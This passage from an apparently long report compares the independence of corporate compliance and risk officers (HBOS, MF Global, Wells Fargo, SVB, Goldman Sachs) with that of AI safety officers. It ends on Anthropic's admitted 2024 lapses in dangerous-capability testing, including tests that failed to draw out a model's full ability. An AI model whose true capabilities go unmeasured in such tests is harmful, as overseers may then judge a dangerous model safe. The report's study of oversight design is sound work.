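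The auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders with several clients. A CCO or an AI safety officer has one employer, works beside the people being monitored and can't rotate to another company every year. The auditors measured smoke with instruments and compared the readings with a fixed limit, while much of a safety officer's work is judgment that nobody can check by repeating a measurement.

An AI developer could still copy much of it. Independent directors could choose the safety officer and set the officer's pay, and an outside evaluator could rerun a random sample of the company's safety tests. If the company reported no dangerous answers in 40 attempts and the evaluator got three, the directors would know something was wrong, even if they couldn't judge the model themselves.

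### When monitors believe their own bias

The Gujarat auditors presumably knew that their readings were false. Laboratory experiments suggest that a monitor can also be biased without intending to be. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked people to play an auditor for either the buyer or the seller of a company and to estimate what the company was worth. The seller's auditors gave higher values than the buyer's.

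The participants also gave private estimates, and the researchers rewarded them for accuracy. The bias remained in these estimates, although it should have disappeared if the participants had only been trying to please their client. Moore and his coauthors concluded that the participants believed their own biased estimates.

We can't infer from an experiment with invented clients how large the bias would be in a real company. Professional training might reduce it, while years of friendship with colleagues and owning a lot of company stock might strengthen it. But because roles were assigned at random, the experiment does show that just being on one side can change a person's honest opinion.

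This matters for the calculation in the previous section, where an officer weighs the harm from a launch against the personal consequences of objecting. That officer knows the launch is dangerous and may keep quiet out of fear. An officer with a sincere bias never makes the comparison, because the launch looks acceptable. Protection from dismissal helps the frightened officer but does little to correct bias. An outside reviewer of the evidence could help in both cases, as long as the reviewer doesn't depend on the company for future work.

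### The evidence for each feature

Researchers have tested some of the five features of independence much better than others. The table lists the features from strongest to weakest support.

| Feature | Main evidence in favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Gujarat's auditors were far more honest when factories couldn't choose or drop them. | The experiment changed pay and checking at the same time, and the auditors were outsiders. |
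| Pay | The same experiment paid auditors from a central fund. Ellul and Yerramilli and Keys and colleagues link risk officers' higher relative pay to better results. | The bank studies measure how much officers earn, not who decides it. |
| Resources and information | Gujarat's technicians repeated measurements. Active, experienced risk committees went with lower losses in the crisis. | Extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little. |
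| Reporting line and access | Banks whose CRO reported to the board did much better in the crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues. | The result rests on 13 banks that chose their own arrangements. |
| Authority | CROs' executive rank is part of the score that predicts lower tail risk. | A seat on the executive board made no clear difference, and none of these studies tested a veto. |

Appointment and removal rank first, but only narrowly ahead of pay, because the Gujarat experiment changed both together. The safest conclusion is that the people being monitored should control neither. The order of the next two is debatable. In an appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) added the reporting line to their score and got similar results. This gives the reporting line a little more support, but it was only one of seven items in the score, so the evidence is weak.

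Authority ranks low more because it has rarely been tested than because it has been shown to fail. Few banks give a risk officer a formal power to stop the CEO, so researchers have had little to compare. This is awkward for Anthropic, because its written rules are strong on the officer's authority, which these studies barely tested, but do not cover appointment, pay and removal, where the evidence is strongest.

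## What compliance officers say about their own independence

The studies in the previous section measured how well monitors performed. In surveys and interviews, compliance officers describe their own work, and some of their answers are worrying. In a 2026 survey of compliance staff, nearly half said that fear of retaliation had at some point stopped them from raising a concern. But the people who answer such surveys aren't a random sample, and they can't easily judge their own independence, so their answers are better evidence of how executives pressure compliance officers than of how often it happens.

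### Fund officers under the SEC rule

*Mutual Fund Compliance Officer Independence and Corporate Governance* (Hoffman, Neill and Stovall, 2008) surveyed fund compliance officers and directors within a few years of Rule 38a-1 taking effect. The paper concluded that the rule, which gives the board control over a CCO's appointment, pay and removal, was a step toward greater independence. It contrasted funds with the rest of American business, where compliance and ethics officers typically report to managers.

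They also wanted the SEC to go further and bar investment advisers from employing fund CCOs, which the SEC had decided against in 2003. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum notes that the SEC believed a CCO who worked for the adviser might have better access to information and more influence over decisions. A survey about independence can't show whether the extra independence would make up for losing those advantages.

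The same three researchers held long phone interviews with ten current and retired ethics officers, whose work overlaps heavily with a CCO's, to learn what the job is like without such a rule. They asked who had hired each officer, who set the officer's pay and who could fire them. They concluded that boards, rather than managers, should hire, supervise and fire ethics officers. Ten interviews are weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, and some of the questions were leading. For example, the researchers asked officers who reported to a manager whether they could do the job better, or with less pressure, if they reported to the board. But they also asked what officers would lose by the change.

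*Do independent directors and chairmen matter?* (Ferris and Yan, 2007), a statistical study of a large sample of fund companies in 2002, seems to conflict with the evidence that boards are valuable. It found that funds with more independent boards were no less likely to have a scandal and performed no better. However, the data come from before the rule, when directors had no CCO of their own. The two findings are compatible if independent directors achieve little until someone tells them what is going on, which is roughly what the SEC concluded from the scandals.

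### Whom compliance officers report to

Compliance Week, a trade publication, asks compliance staff every year whom they report to. In 2023, 39% of 322 respondents named the legal department, 34% the CEO, 21% a board committee and 17% the board itself, according to Nicodemus (2023). Respondents could give several answers, so between 21% and 38% reported to directors. In 2024 the CEO was the most common answer, at 43%, and the share naming the board rose to 21%, according to Compliance Week's *Survey*. By 2025 the most common answer was again the general counsel or legal department, as Nicodemus reports in *CCOs more likely to report to general counsel than any other executive*.

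The change probably reflects who answered the survey, since it is unlikely that many companies moved compliance out of the legal department in 2024 and back a year later. Compliance Week's *Inside the Mind of the CCO* reports 227 respondents in 2024, including 67 CCOs and more than 50 junior staff. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size could miss the true figure by about six percentage points in either direction.

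The results also depend on which companies take part. Nicodemus found that small and heavily regulated companies were more likely to put compliance directly under the CEO. *Survey reveals more compliance and ethics professionals now have a seat*, an older survey by two associations of compliance officers (SCCE and HCCA), found that among departments that didn't report to the board, half reported to the CEO and only a fifth to the legal department. At listed companies, though, half reported to the general counsel.

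These figures show that most compliance officers don't report to directors, but they are too rough to show a trend. They may also overstate how many officers the board supervises, since an officer who sends the audit committee a quarterly report might answer "board committee" even if the CEO sets their bonus.

### Time alone with directors

Private meetings between the CCO and directors, which the SEC requires at funds, seem to be much less common elsewhere. NAVEX, which sells compliance software, surveyed nearly 1,000 risk and compliance professionals for its 2025 report. According to JD Supra's *The Expanding Role of the Board of Directors in Compliance*, 64% said their board received periodic compliance reports, but only 37% said it held private sessions with compliance. The true share of boards holding private sessions could be somewhat higher, because junior staff may not know whom the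 CCO meets.

NAVEX surveyed nearly 1,200 people for its *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026). Of these, 54% said their board received regular updates, and 40% said it heard about significant investigations. One in five said the board got involved mainly during a crisis or a regulator's inquiry.

CCOs don't rank the board as their biggest problem, however. KPMG's *Feeling the pressure* (2026) surveyed 725 CCOs at large companies in eight countries about their main challenges over the next two years. New regulatory requirements came first (33%), and improving the board's oversight and involvement came sixth out of 18 (22%). The sample is better than most because it consists entirely of CCOs. But none of the 18 published answers concerns retaliation, personal liability or pressure from executives, so the results can't show how much CCOs worry about those.

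### Retaliation

In 2026 Compliance Week, the website Radical Compliance and Case IQ, a company that sells whistleblower hotlines, surveyed 328 compliance professionals about retaliation. Compliance Week (2026) presented the results in June as the first measure of how common retaliation is. Case IQ's *Retaliation Against Compliance Officers* reports that 36% were uncomfortable raising serious concerns with their current employer, while 55% were comfortable. At some point in their careers, 48% had stayed silent because they feared retaliation. Of those surveyed, 70% said they had suffered retaliation, and another 9% thought they had but weren't certain.

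The 70% is a poor estimate of how common retaliation is. The organizers promoted the survey on a podcast, and JD Supra's *Compliance into the Weeds* carried a public link to it, so people with a grievance had more reason to take part. If only 40% of compliance officers had suffered retaliation, but they were three and a half times as likely to answer as those who had not, the survey would still show 70%. Differences of that size are quite possible when few people respond. HCCA, for example, emailed its *2024 Healthcare Chief Compliance Officer and Staff Salary Survey* (2024) to about 45,000 people and got 2,209 completed responses, or about 5%.

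Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as retaliation. An officer who lost a bonus because of poor work may sincerely believe it was retaliation for a warning they gave the same year.

Most surveys of compliance staff miss people whom a CEO has driven out of the profession, so the annual surveys are likely to make the job look safer than it is. The retaliation survey is likely to make it look more dangerous than it is, because it reached unusually many officers who had lost a job. Of its 328 respondents, 141 (43%) said that an employer had fired them or laid them off in retaliation, which is probably far above the share in the profession as a whole.

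Retaliation against compliance officers more often takes the form of exclusion from meetings (64%), bad-mouthing (59.5%) or unwanted changes of role (49%) than firing (28%), according to Compliance Podcast Network's *Compliance into the Weeds*. Neither protection against removal nor board-set pay stops a CEO from leaving the compliance officer out of a meeting about next month's launch, and the officer may then learn of the decision too late to object. An officer probably needs a written right to information as well.

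According to Case IQ, more than half of the respondents had first taken their concern to their immediate manager, and nearly a quarter said that manager was mainly responsible for the retaliation. A CCO's immediate manager is often the CEO or the general counsel, so a right to bypass them is important even if most managers take bad news well.

Reporting the retaliation seldom helped. Among respondents whose employer had heard about it, 53% said the company neither investigated nor took corrective action, and only 4% said it acted against those responsible. Few people turned to outsiders. Most (83%) didn't consider going to a regulator or the police, though some disputes weren't matters for either. Only 13% of those who had lost their jobs sued. About two-thirds of the small group who sued an employer were satisfied with the result, usually a settlement, so Trevor Murray's fourteen years in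 court are not typical. But a law that lets officers sue after retaliation does little to deter a CEO if hardly any officers use it.

Tom Fox and Matt Kelly, who host the podcast, suggest requiring companies to disclose a CCO's departure and giving CCOs safeguards against termination like those in India's banking rules. Disclosure would take little effort, and a CEO might hesitate to fire a CCO if investors would ask why.

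### Earning influence

Officers can also be ineffective without anyone retaliating against them. Treviño and colleagues interviewed 40 ethics and compliance officers for *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014). Companies had hired most of them to help answer outside challenges to the company's legitimacy, but the officers had trouble getting colleagues to accept the compliance role itself as legitimate.

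One difficulty is that officers have no visible results to point to when they do their job well. In *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017), Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, says that "the absence of scandal is your success". Officers tried to show their success with numbers, such as how many employees they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. These numbers are ambiguous, because more calls, for example, could mean that staff trust the hotline or that more people are misbehaving. Some officers avoided the word "ethics" and talked about business principles or integrity instead.

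*Growth through ethical identity work*, a later study from the same group (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues), found that coworkers see these officers as threatening and that the officers feel threatened in return. This supports DeStefano's argument that coworkers keep information from people they regard as outsiders.

The Mutual Fund Directors Forum similarly considers interpersonal skills typically as important as technical ones when choosing a CCO, because CCOs generally have no authority over the departments they rely on for information. Many of the people and tools they need for testing also belong to those departments.

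Others put more weight on structure. The Ethics Resource Center, in a 2007 white paper quoted in an SCCE article, called the reporting line "perhaps the single biggest influence" on an officer's credibility and authority. The interviews suggest this is only partly right. Reporting to the board can get an officer a hearing from directors, but it doesn't make an engineer more willing to mention a strange test result.

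An officer whose influence depends on colleagues' goodwill has a reason to save objections for the worst cases, and may find it hard to tell which those are. Protection from removal doesn't help with this, because colleagues can withdraw their goodwill without firing the officer.

An AI safety officer would have an even harder time proving success, since the job is to prevent disasters that have never happened. Jared Kaplan presumably didn't have to earn his colleagues' acceptance, because he co-founded Anthropic, but a manager hired to replace him would.

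### Whether formal systems change conduct

Much of what regulators ask for is formal: written policies, training, hotlines and a named officer. Australia's competition and consumer regulator began encouraging companies to set up such systems in 1991, and sometimes forced them to. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses on how fully they had implemented these systems. The survey is much broader than any of those above, but it measures what companies had put in place rather than how they behaved afterwards. Krawiec warned that a company can have every element of a compliance system without changing its behaviour.

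In NAVEX's survey, 41% of respondents who gave their compliance program the highest rating said their organization had had no compliance problems in the past two years, compared with 34% of those who gave theirs the lowest. The gap is small given that the top-rated programs had 60 staff on average and the lowest-rated had three. But more can go wrong in a larger organization, and a good program uncovers problems that a weak one would miss, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra staff were useless.

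Executives' behavior made a somewhat clearer difference. Among respondents who said senior leaders had tolerated more compliance risk for the sake of business goals, 23% reported legal or regulatory action against their organization, compared with 15% of those who said leaders had set a good example. This is consistent with Bushman and colleagues' finding that risk management at banks weakened under materialistic CEOs. However, the same person rated the leaders and reported the legal action, and someone whose company had just paid a fine might well judge its leaders more harshly.

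NAVEX also found that 15% of respondents thought senior leaders had impeded compliance staff. Among top executives, 88% called compliance a strategic advantage and 47% called it a "necessary evil", so at least a third of them chose both.

### Comfort is not independence

The survey answers and the statistical studies agree fairly well on who should control the post. Hoffman and colleagues favored board control of appointment, pay and removal. The Gujarat experiment supports this view, and Aebi and colleagues' comparison of banks supports it more weakly.

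Survey answers and research on outcomes conflict over the value of rank. In Compliance Week's 2024 survey, 74% of compliance professionals said they had a regular seat at the leadership table, which the publication welcomed. Yet Aebi and colleagues found no clear link between a risk officer's seat on a bank's executive board and the bank's returns in the financial crisis. Pernell and her coauthors describe risk officers who gained influence and then favored risky derivatives. Those officers would probably have reported good access and influence in a survey.

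The same difficulty affects the 55% who felt comfortable raising serious concerns. Some presumably have good protection, but others may seldom see anything to object to because they have come to share the executives' view. Like the people in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, they can't report a bias they are unaware of. Even monitors who know their reports are false, as Gujarat's auditors probably did, are unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

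Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about decisions instead of feelings. Prosecutors already ask whether compliance has ever stopped or changed a deal, and researchers can check the answer against the company's records.

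## Cases of officers who opposed executives

Official inquiries provide better evidence of actual decisions than surveys do, because investigators can read board minutes and question witnesses under oath. HBOS and MF Global each replaced an officer who had taken his warnings to directors in person, and both companies later collapsed. At Wells Fargo, a risk officer helped the executive she was supposed to check. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer (CRO) for about eight months. Control staff did better at Goldman Sachs, which cut its mortgage exposure before the market collapsed, but they had the finance chief's support. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so these cases are better evidence of how officers lose disputes with executives than of how often that happens.

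### Paul Moore at HBOS

In 2002, Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and Bank of Scotland. In a memo to Parliament, reprinted by the risk consultancy Kamakura, he wrote that he reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis, and oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator. The FSA had to approve whoever held the post, but HBOS could dismiss him without the FSA's consent.

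Moore had access to directors, and in 2004 he presented his research to the audit committee. According to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, he says he warned that the bank was "going too fast", with aggressive sales and lending that put customers and financial stability at risk. The journalist Ian Fraser reports Moore's claim that the CEO, James Crosby, personally fired him that November. Crosby described the dismissal as part of a restructuring, and the Herald quotes him as denying that the bank removed Moore "because he was a source of challenge". Moore replied that his job could not have been redundant because regulation required someone to do it.

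Moore took his complaint to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in December 2004, and the accounting firm KPMG reviewed it. KPMG found no evidence that the bank had dismissed him for being "excessively robust", according to the BBC's *Making sense of the Crosby case* (2009). Moore's lawyers called the review imbalanced. The FSA (2009) later said that it and KPMG had fully investigated his allegations and concluded that the bank's changes were appropriate.

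KPMG was a poor choice of reviewer because it was both the bank's auditor and Moore's former employer. By the time the dispute became public in 2009, HBOS was paying it more than £11 million a year, according to domain-b's *Former HBOS CEO quits as UK's FSA chief* (2009). Press accounts disagree on whether the bank or the FSA commissioned the work. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment suggests that an auditor in KPMG's position could be biased and still believe its own conclusions. A finding of "no evidence" about a CEO's motive is also weak, since few CEOs would write such a motive down. Moore settled his claim for unfair dismissal out of court, so no tribunal ruled on it.

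HBOS failed in October 2008 and needed a government rescue. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from the regulator in February 2009, soon after Moore's memo became public. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) estimated that losses in the bank's corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made it insolvent regardless of its funding. Bright Law's *Case study* reproduces the commission's verdict that the risk function was a "cardinal area of weakness" with low status compared with the divisions it checked. The commission also blamed the "degradation of the risk function" after Moore's dismissal, in a passage Fraser quotes, and called the weakness "a matter of design".

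These findings support Moore's account of how little standing the risk function had. They support his warning less clearly, although many people have treated them as proof that he was right. He had concentrated on sales culture, which was mainly a problem in the retail business. The commission found that central risk staff understood retail best and challenged it most, and that the ruinous losses came from divisions where their challenge was much weaker. HBOS might therefore still have failed if Moore had kept his job.

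The regulator, the FSA, had less excuse than the bank's directors. It had told HBOS in 2004 that the bank's risk functions needed more influence over the business, according to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FSA's successors, the FCA and PRA, concluded that the FSA had identified several of the key risks before 2005 but failed to deal with them effectively. It found no evidence that Crosby, who had sat on the FSA's board, had improperly influenced the FSA's supervision of the bank.

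### Michael Roseman at MF Global

In 2008 an employee's unauthorized trades cost MF Global, a New York commodities broker, $141 million overnight. The firm hired Michael Roseman as chief risk officer (CRO) to prevent a repeat. In *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012), he told Congress that he reported to the CEO and gave regular reports to the board. Jon Corzine, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs and former governor of New Jersey, became CEO in March 2010 and also chaired the board.

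Corzine wanted to profit from the bonds of financially troubled European governments. MF Global bought the bonds and borrowed against them until they matured, an arrangement that let it record a profit immediately under the accounting rules. Corzine expected a European bailout fund to protect the firm against default. But if the bonds fell in price before they matured, lenders could demand more cash as security, so MF Global could run out of money even if every government paid in full.

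Below a certain level of risk, Roseman and Corzine could set limits on the positions together. In the summer of 2010 they disagreed about the danger of default but settled on a limit of $1 billion. By mid-September the limits had grown to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, with Roseman's approval. He then told Corzine that any further increase would have to go to the board. The House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) traces what happened next:

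| Date | Limit on the positions | The risk officer's view |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman raised concerns about running short of cash |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman presented scenarios in which many lenders demanded cash at once |
| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | His successor, Michael Stockman, supported the increase |
| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supported it if the finance chief made sure there was enough cash |
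| August 2011 | No further additions | Stockman had advised against any increase |

In November 2010 executives asked Roseman to present their request for a higher limit, and he did so along with his analysis of why a higher limit was dangerous. Some directors thought it implausible that all the lenders would demand cash at the same time. The board approved the request on condition that it review the limits again early in 2011.

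By then Corzine was already looking for Roseman's replacement. He had hired a search firm in September, the month the dispute first reached the board. In November, according to Roseman's lawyer, Corzine told Roseman to report to Bradley Abelow, the chief operating officer and a longtime colleague of Corzine's, instead of directly to the board. In January 2011 the company replaced Roseman with immediate effect.

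Corzine said he needed a risk officer who better understood the business MF Global was moving into. In the House Financial Services Committee's *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012), Roseman testified that he "fully" disagreed with this view of his background, and that his views on risk had probably played a part in the decision to replace him. The timing of the search supports him. But Corzine's explanation isn't absurd, because he was trying to turn a broker into an investment bank.

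Stockman's experience suggests that anyone in the job would have faced pressure. In February 2011 a director, Martin Glynn, warned him that he would be under "tremendous pressure" to approve higher limits. Stockman found the risks acceptable for several months, but in July, as European markets worsened, he urged Corzine to reduce them. The board thought hedging the positions would cost too much and decided to let them shrink as the bonds matured. MF Global filed for bankruptcy on October 31, after credit downgrades and demands for cash, with a $1.6 billion shortfall in its customers' funds. Stockman testified that, as far as he knew, none of the bonds had defaulted, so Roseman's warning about cash had proved more accurate than his warning about default.

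The staff report warrants some caution because Republican staff wrote it about a former Democratic governor and took parts of the timeline from the two risk officers, who had reputations to protect. Board minutes and a memo to the directors support the limits for November 2010 and March 2011, but the other entries in the table rest mainly on the two officers' accounts.

### Whether access to the board is enough

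Under the Sentencing Guidelines, direct access to the board is the main structural protection for a CCO. Roseman had that access, or something close to it, but the directors heard his objections and still raised the limit twice in three months.

The committee's staff put much of the blame on the change in Roseman's reporting line, which they said deprived the board of an independent assessment. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the board had received his assessment in September and again in November and sided with Corzine both times. Stockman also reported to Abelow but testified that he still had access to the board, and the directors stopped adding to the positions after he warned them. Stockman seems to have done better than Roseman mainly because the market had already moved against the company.

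Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the directors didn't use what they knew. In the model, a better-informed board is more likely to overrule a CEO if its goals differ from the CEO's. MF Global kept losing money, and its directors needed profits as badly as Corzine did. They also had to choose between a risk officer's scenarios and the confidence of Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs. In June 2011, when the directors asked to meet without managers, Corzine remarked outside the room that if they didn't think he was the "right guy", maybe they should find someone else. The directors approved the $8.5 billion limit.

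A defender of board access could reply that Roseman's was poor, because the CEO chaired the board and Roseman had to present the CEO's request along with his own doubts. Regular private meetings like those Rule 38a-1 requires at mutual funds would have let him speak more freely. They might also have given a director like Glynn, who was worried himself, a chance to ask what Roseman would do in the board's place.

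The effect of removal protection is harder to assess. The board that approved the positions would probably have agreed to replace the officer who objected to them, and Stockman says its members interviewed him for the job. Still, a rule requiring the board's consent would have forced Corzine to give the directors a reason before he told Roseman to leave, which he did a few weeks before they were due to review the limits again.

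MF Global shows that a CRO's access to the board isn't always enough. This is consistent with Aebi and colleagues' finding that banks did better in the crisis when the CRO reported to the board, since an arrangement can help on average and still fail in a particular case.

The case is especially relevant to Anthropic because Roseman and Corzine jointly controlled the smaller limits, much as Anthropic's CEO and responsible scaling officer jointly decide on each Risk Report. Joint control drew Roseman into a series of compromises that let positions grow from less than $500 million in March 2010 to as much as $2 billion by September. It also let him take the dispute to the board, but he could only advise once the board took over the decision.

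### Wells Fargo's risk officers

For years, branch employees at Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because managers set them sales targets they couldn't otherwise meet. Carrie Tolstedt ran the division that included the branches, the Community Bank. Its group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt, whose business she was checking. Russ Anderson could have taken the problem to the bank's central risk department or, through it, to the board.

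Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. MarketWatch's *10 shocking passages from the Wells Fargo report on aggressive sales practices* reports that the directors found Tolstedt and her risk officer had worked to keep people outside the division from learning about problems. They withheld from the board the number of employees the bank had fired for sales abuses. The official findings do not describe a risk officer who tried to oppose Tolstedt and failed.

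The bank's central control staff could have found out more for themselves. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed a decentralized structure and a habit of deferring to the business units. According to Shared Assessments, an industry body, internal audit rated the Community Bank's risk culture "strong" in 2013 and 2014 and still called it "satisfactory" in March 2016, ten months after a lawsuit over the bank's sales practices. So an independent internal audit department doesn't guarantee that problems are found either, if the auditors mostly check that controls exist.

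The independent directors had an interest in this account because they were less to blame if they had known little. But a separate proceeding also went against the bank's control staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, charged Tolstedt, Russ Anderson, the general counsel and two senior auditors. OFIA's *In the Matter of Carrie Tolstedt* (2022), a summary of the case, reports that an administrative judge found the sales misconduct had threatened the bank's safety, soundness and reputation. In January 2025 the OCC ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking. In 2020 it had settled with Michael Loughlin, the former CRO of the whole bank, for $1.25 million.

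Those penalties give later risk officers a reason to speak up, as supporters of personal liability hope. But Moore and Roseman lost their jobs within months of their warnings, while the order against Russ Anderson came more than eight years after the scandal broke. An officer who fears being fired soon may give little weight to a regulator's penalty that could be years away.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the rules for bank risk officers

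Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, had stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December and was based in New York, across the country from most of the bank's other top executives.

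SVB is an example of a bank doing without the officer altogether, not of retaliation, since nothing in its disclosure suggests that Izurieta had opposed the executives. The post was vacant for eight months while interest rates rose quickly. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that SVB's board and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that the Fed's own supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was. A CRO might not have saved SVB, because it had bought many of the bonds before 2022 and selling them would have meant admitting large losses.

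The rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act required SVB to have a CRO. By 2022 that requirement applied to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and SVB's parent had about twice that. The CRO needed experience managing risk at large, complex firms, and the CRO's pay had to be consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks. But the rules set no deadline for filling a vacancy and didn't require the board's consent to remove the officer.

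Other banking authorities have gone further. The OCC's 2014 guidelines for large national banks come close to Rule 38a-1. They call for the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who should have unrestricted access to directors. Under the guidelines, no head of a business unit should oversee the risk department, as one did in Wells Fargo's Community Bank. SVB had a state charter, so the guidelines didn't cover it. In the European Union, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. India's central bank requires a fixed term for the post, and ending it early requires the board's approval and notice to the regulator.

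The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended in 2015 that banks generally disclose a CRO's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with their supervisor. SVB revealed the dates of its CRO vacancy in a 2023 proxy statement. If it had announced in April 2022 that nobody was doing the job, investors and large depositors could have asked why. A similar rule would suit AI developers, since Anthropic, for example, does not have to announce a change of responsible scaling officer.

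### Goldman Sachs cuts its mortgage exposure

In December 2006, Goldman Sachs' mortgage traders lost money for several days in a row. David Viniar, the finance chief, noticed the losses in the profit figures he read every day and called a meeting on December 14 with the traders, their managers and staff from the independent control and risk groups. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that they couldn't agree on where the housing market was going but grew worried about the swings in price. They decided to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce the bank's overall bet on housing. A trader who attended part of the meeting testified to the same committee that the desk had been instructed to cut its risk.

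The bank did so, and then bet against mortgages. It fared much better over the next two years than most of its rivals. Control staff had several advantages in that meeting that Roseman lacked. Viniar could give orders to the traders without waiting for a board meeting. Control staff could also point to a series of actual losses, whereas Roseman had to argue from hypothetical scenarios.

The meeting was a weak test of independence, because nobody senior seems to have fought the decision. Craig Broderick, whom *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* identifies as the bank's CRO, didn't have to overcome opposition from his CEO. The meeting does show that a risk department can work well when a top executive wants to hear from it.

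The outcome was also much better for Goldman than for its customers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published an internal email that summarized a December meeting with Viniar and included the line "let's be aggressive distributing things". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the subcommittee's staff report, found that Goldman used complex mortgage securities to move its risk onto clients and profited when some of those securities failed. In 2010 the bank paid $550 million to settle SEC charges over one of these securities. Its control staff had protected the firm's money, which is a CRO's job. An AI safety officer has to protect people outside the company, and can't count on a finance chief to raise the alarm when those people will bear the losses.

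Between 2009 and 2013, compliance staff at Goldman Sachs repeatedly refused to accept Jho Low, a Malaysian financier, as a private client because they doubted the source of his wealth. In 2012 and 2013, the bank still arranged $6.5 billion in bonds for 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which Low and others stole billions. Control staff suspected that Low was involved in the bond deals and asked the bankers, who denied it. According to the Justice Department's 2020 settlement with the bank, the control staff didn't take reasonable steps to check. They had enough authority to turn Low away as a client, but on the bond deals they relied on information from bankers who would earn money if the deals went ahead.

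### Why successes stay out of sight

The public knows about the refusals to accept Low only because the bond deals became a scandal. If Goldman had also turned down the bond deals, it would have had no reason to tell anyone, and Low could have sued or gone to another bank. A company gains little by announcing that it nearly did something illegal or reckless. Compliance officers also owe their employers confidentiality.

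Many of a CCO's successes never become disputes. A manager who expects the CCO to object may change or drop a proposal before sending it, and even the CCO may not find out.

An officer's success can also be impossible to recognize. If MF Global's directors had sided with Roseman in September 2010 and kept the limit at $2 billion, the bonds would have paid out in full, and he might have been remembered for costing the company a year of easy profits.

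Public cases can badly understate how often officers win. Suppose officers oppose 1,000 proposals and win 900 times. If one win in 300 becomes public, and one loss in five ends in a disaster that leads to an inquiry, the public will hear of three wins and 20 losses. Officers would seem to win 13% of the time instead of 90%. These numbers are invented, but the real bias runs in the same direction. Regulators who routinely examine companies could avoid it by asking which deals compliance has stopped, as prosecutors already do.

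### What the officers had when they won and lost

The table leaves out pay, about which the investigators published little, and SVB, which had no officer in the post.

| Case | Removal | Access to directors | Authority | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, mortgages | Not tested | Not needed | The finance chief could order a cut | Daily profit figures | Won |
| Goldman Sachs, Jho Low | Not tested | Not needed | Could refuse a client | Bankers hid his role in the bonds | Kept him out as a client but didn't stop the bonds |
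| HBOS | The bank dismissed him | Presented to the audit committee | Oversight, with no known veto | Better on retail than on corporate lending | Lost |
| MF Global | The CEO replaced him | Regular reports to the board | Set smaller limits jointly with the CEO, then advised the board | Detailed | Lost |
| Wells Fargo | Worked for the executive she checked | Mainly through others | Little sign that she used any | Had it but helped keep it from the board | Did not oppose |

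Both officers who lost their jobs had access to directors, and Roseman also had good information. Control staff won where they, or an executive who agreed with them, could make the decision. Authority therefore looks more important here than in the statistical studies, which hardly tested it. Five cases are too few to settle how important it is, particularly since no CEO is known to have opposed the two decisions that control staff won at Goldman.

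None of these officers is known to have had removal protection, so the cases can't show how much it helps. Mutual fund CCOs have had it since 2004 and would be the natural group to study, but if one talked an adviser out of a bad idea, there would be as little record of it as for any other officer.

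## What AI safety officers have done in practice

No AI safety officer is publicly known to have stopped a release that the CEO wanted. AI developers have held models back several times, mostly in 2026, but a chief executive or the company announced most of these decisions, and some of the decisions followed accidents. The officers may have done much that outsiders can't see. The record covers only about four years and includes little about companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

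### Anthropic's lapses of 2024

When Anthropic published the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first. Anthropic admitted four lapses:

1. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
2. It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others that it considered better, without amending the policy first.
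3. Some tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts or letting it reason step by step.
4. In one subject area, it hadn't designed the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. That is easy to believe of the three days, but the third lapse is more worrying because a test that doesn't show what a model can do may make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought a large underestimate of what a model could do was unlikely, and it began to track such gaps.

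It dealt with the other three lapses at least partly by changing the policy. It extended the deadline to six months, clarified the rule on replacing tests, and noted in the new version that its methods couldn't yet measure the safety margin with confidence. There was a case for each change, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one. But a bank's CCO who files a report three days late can't respond by doubling the legal deadline.

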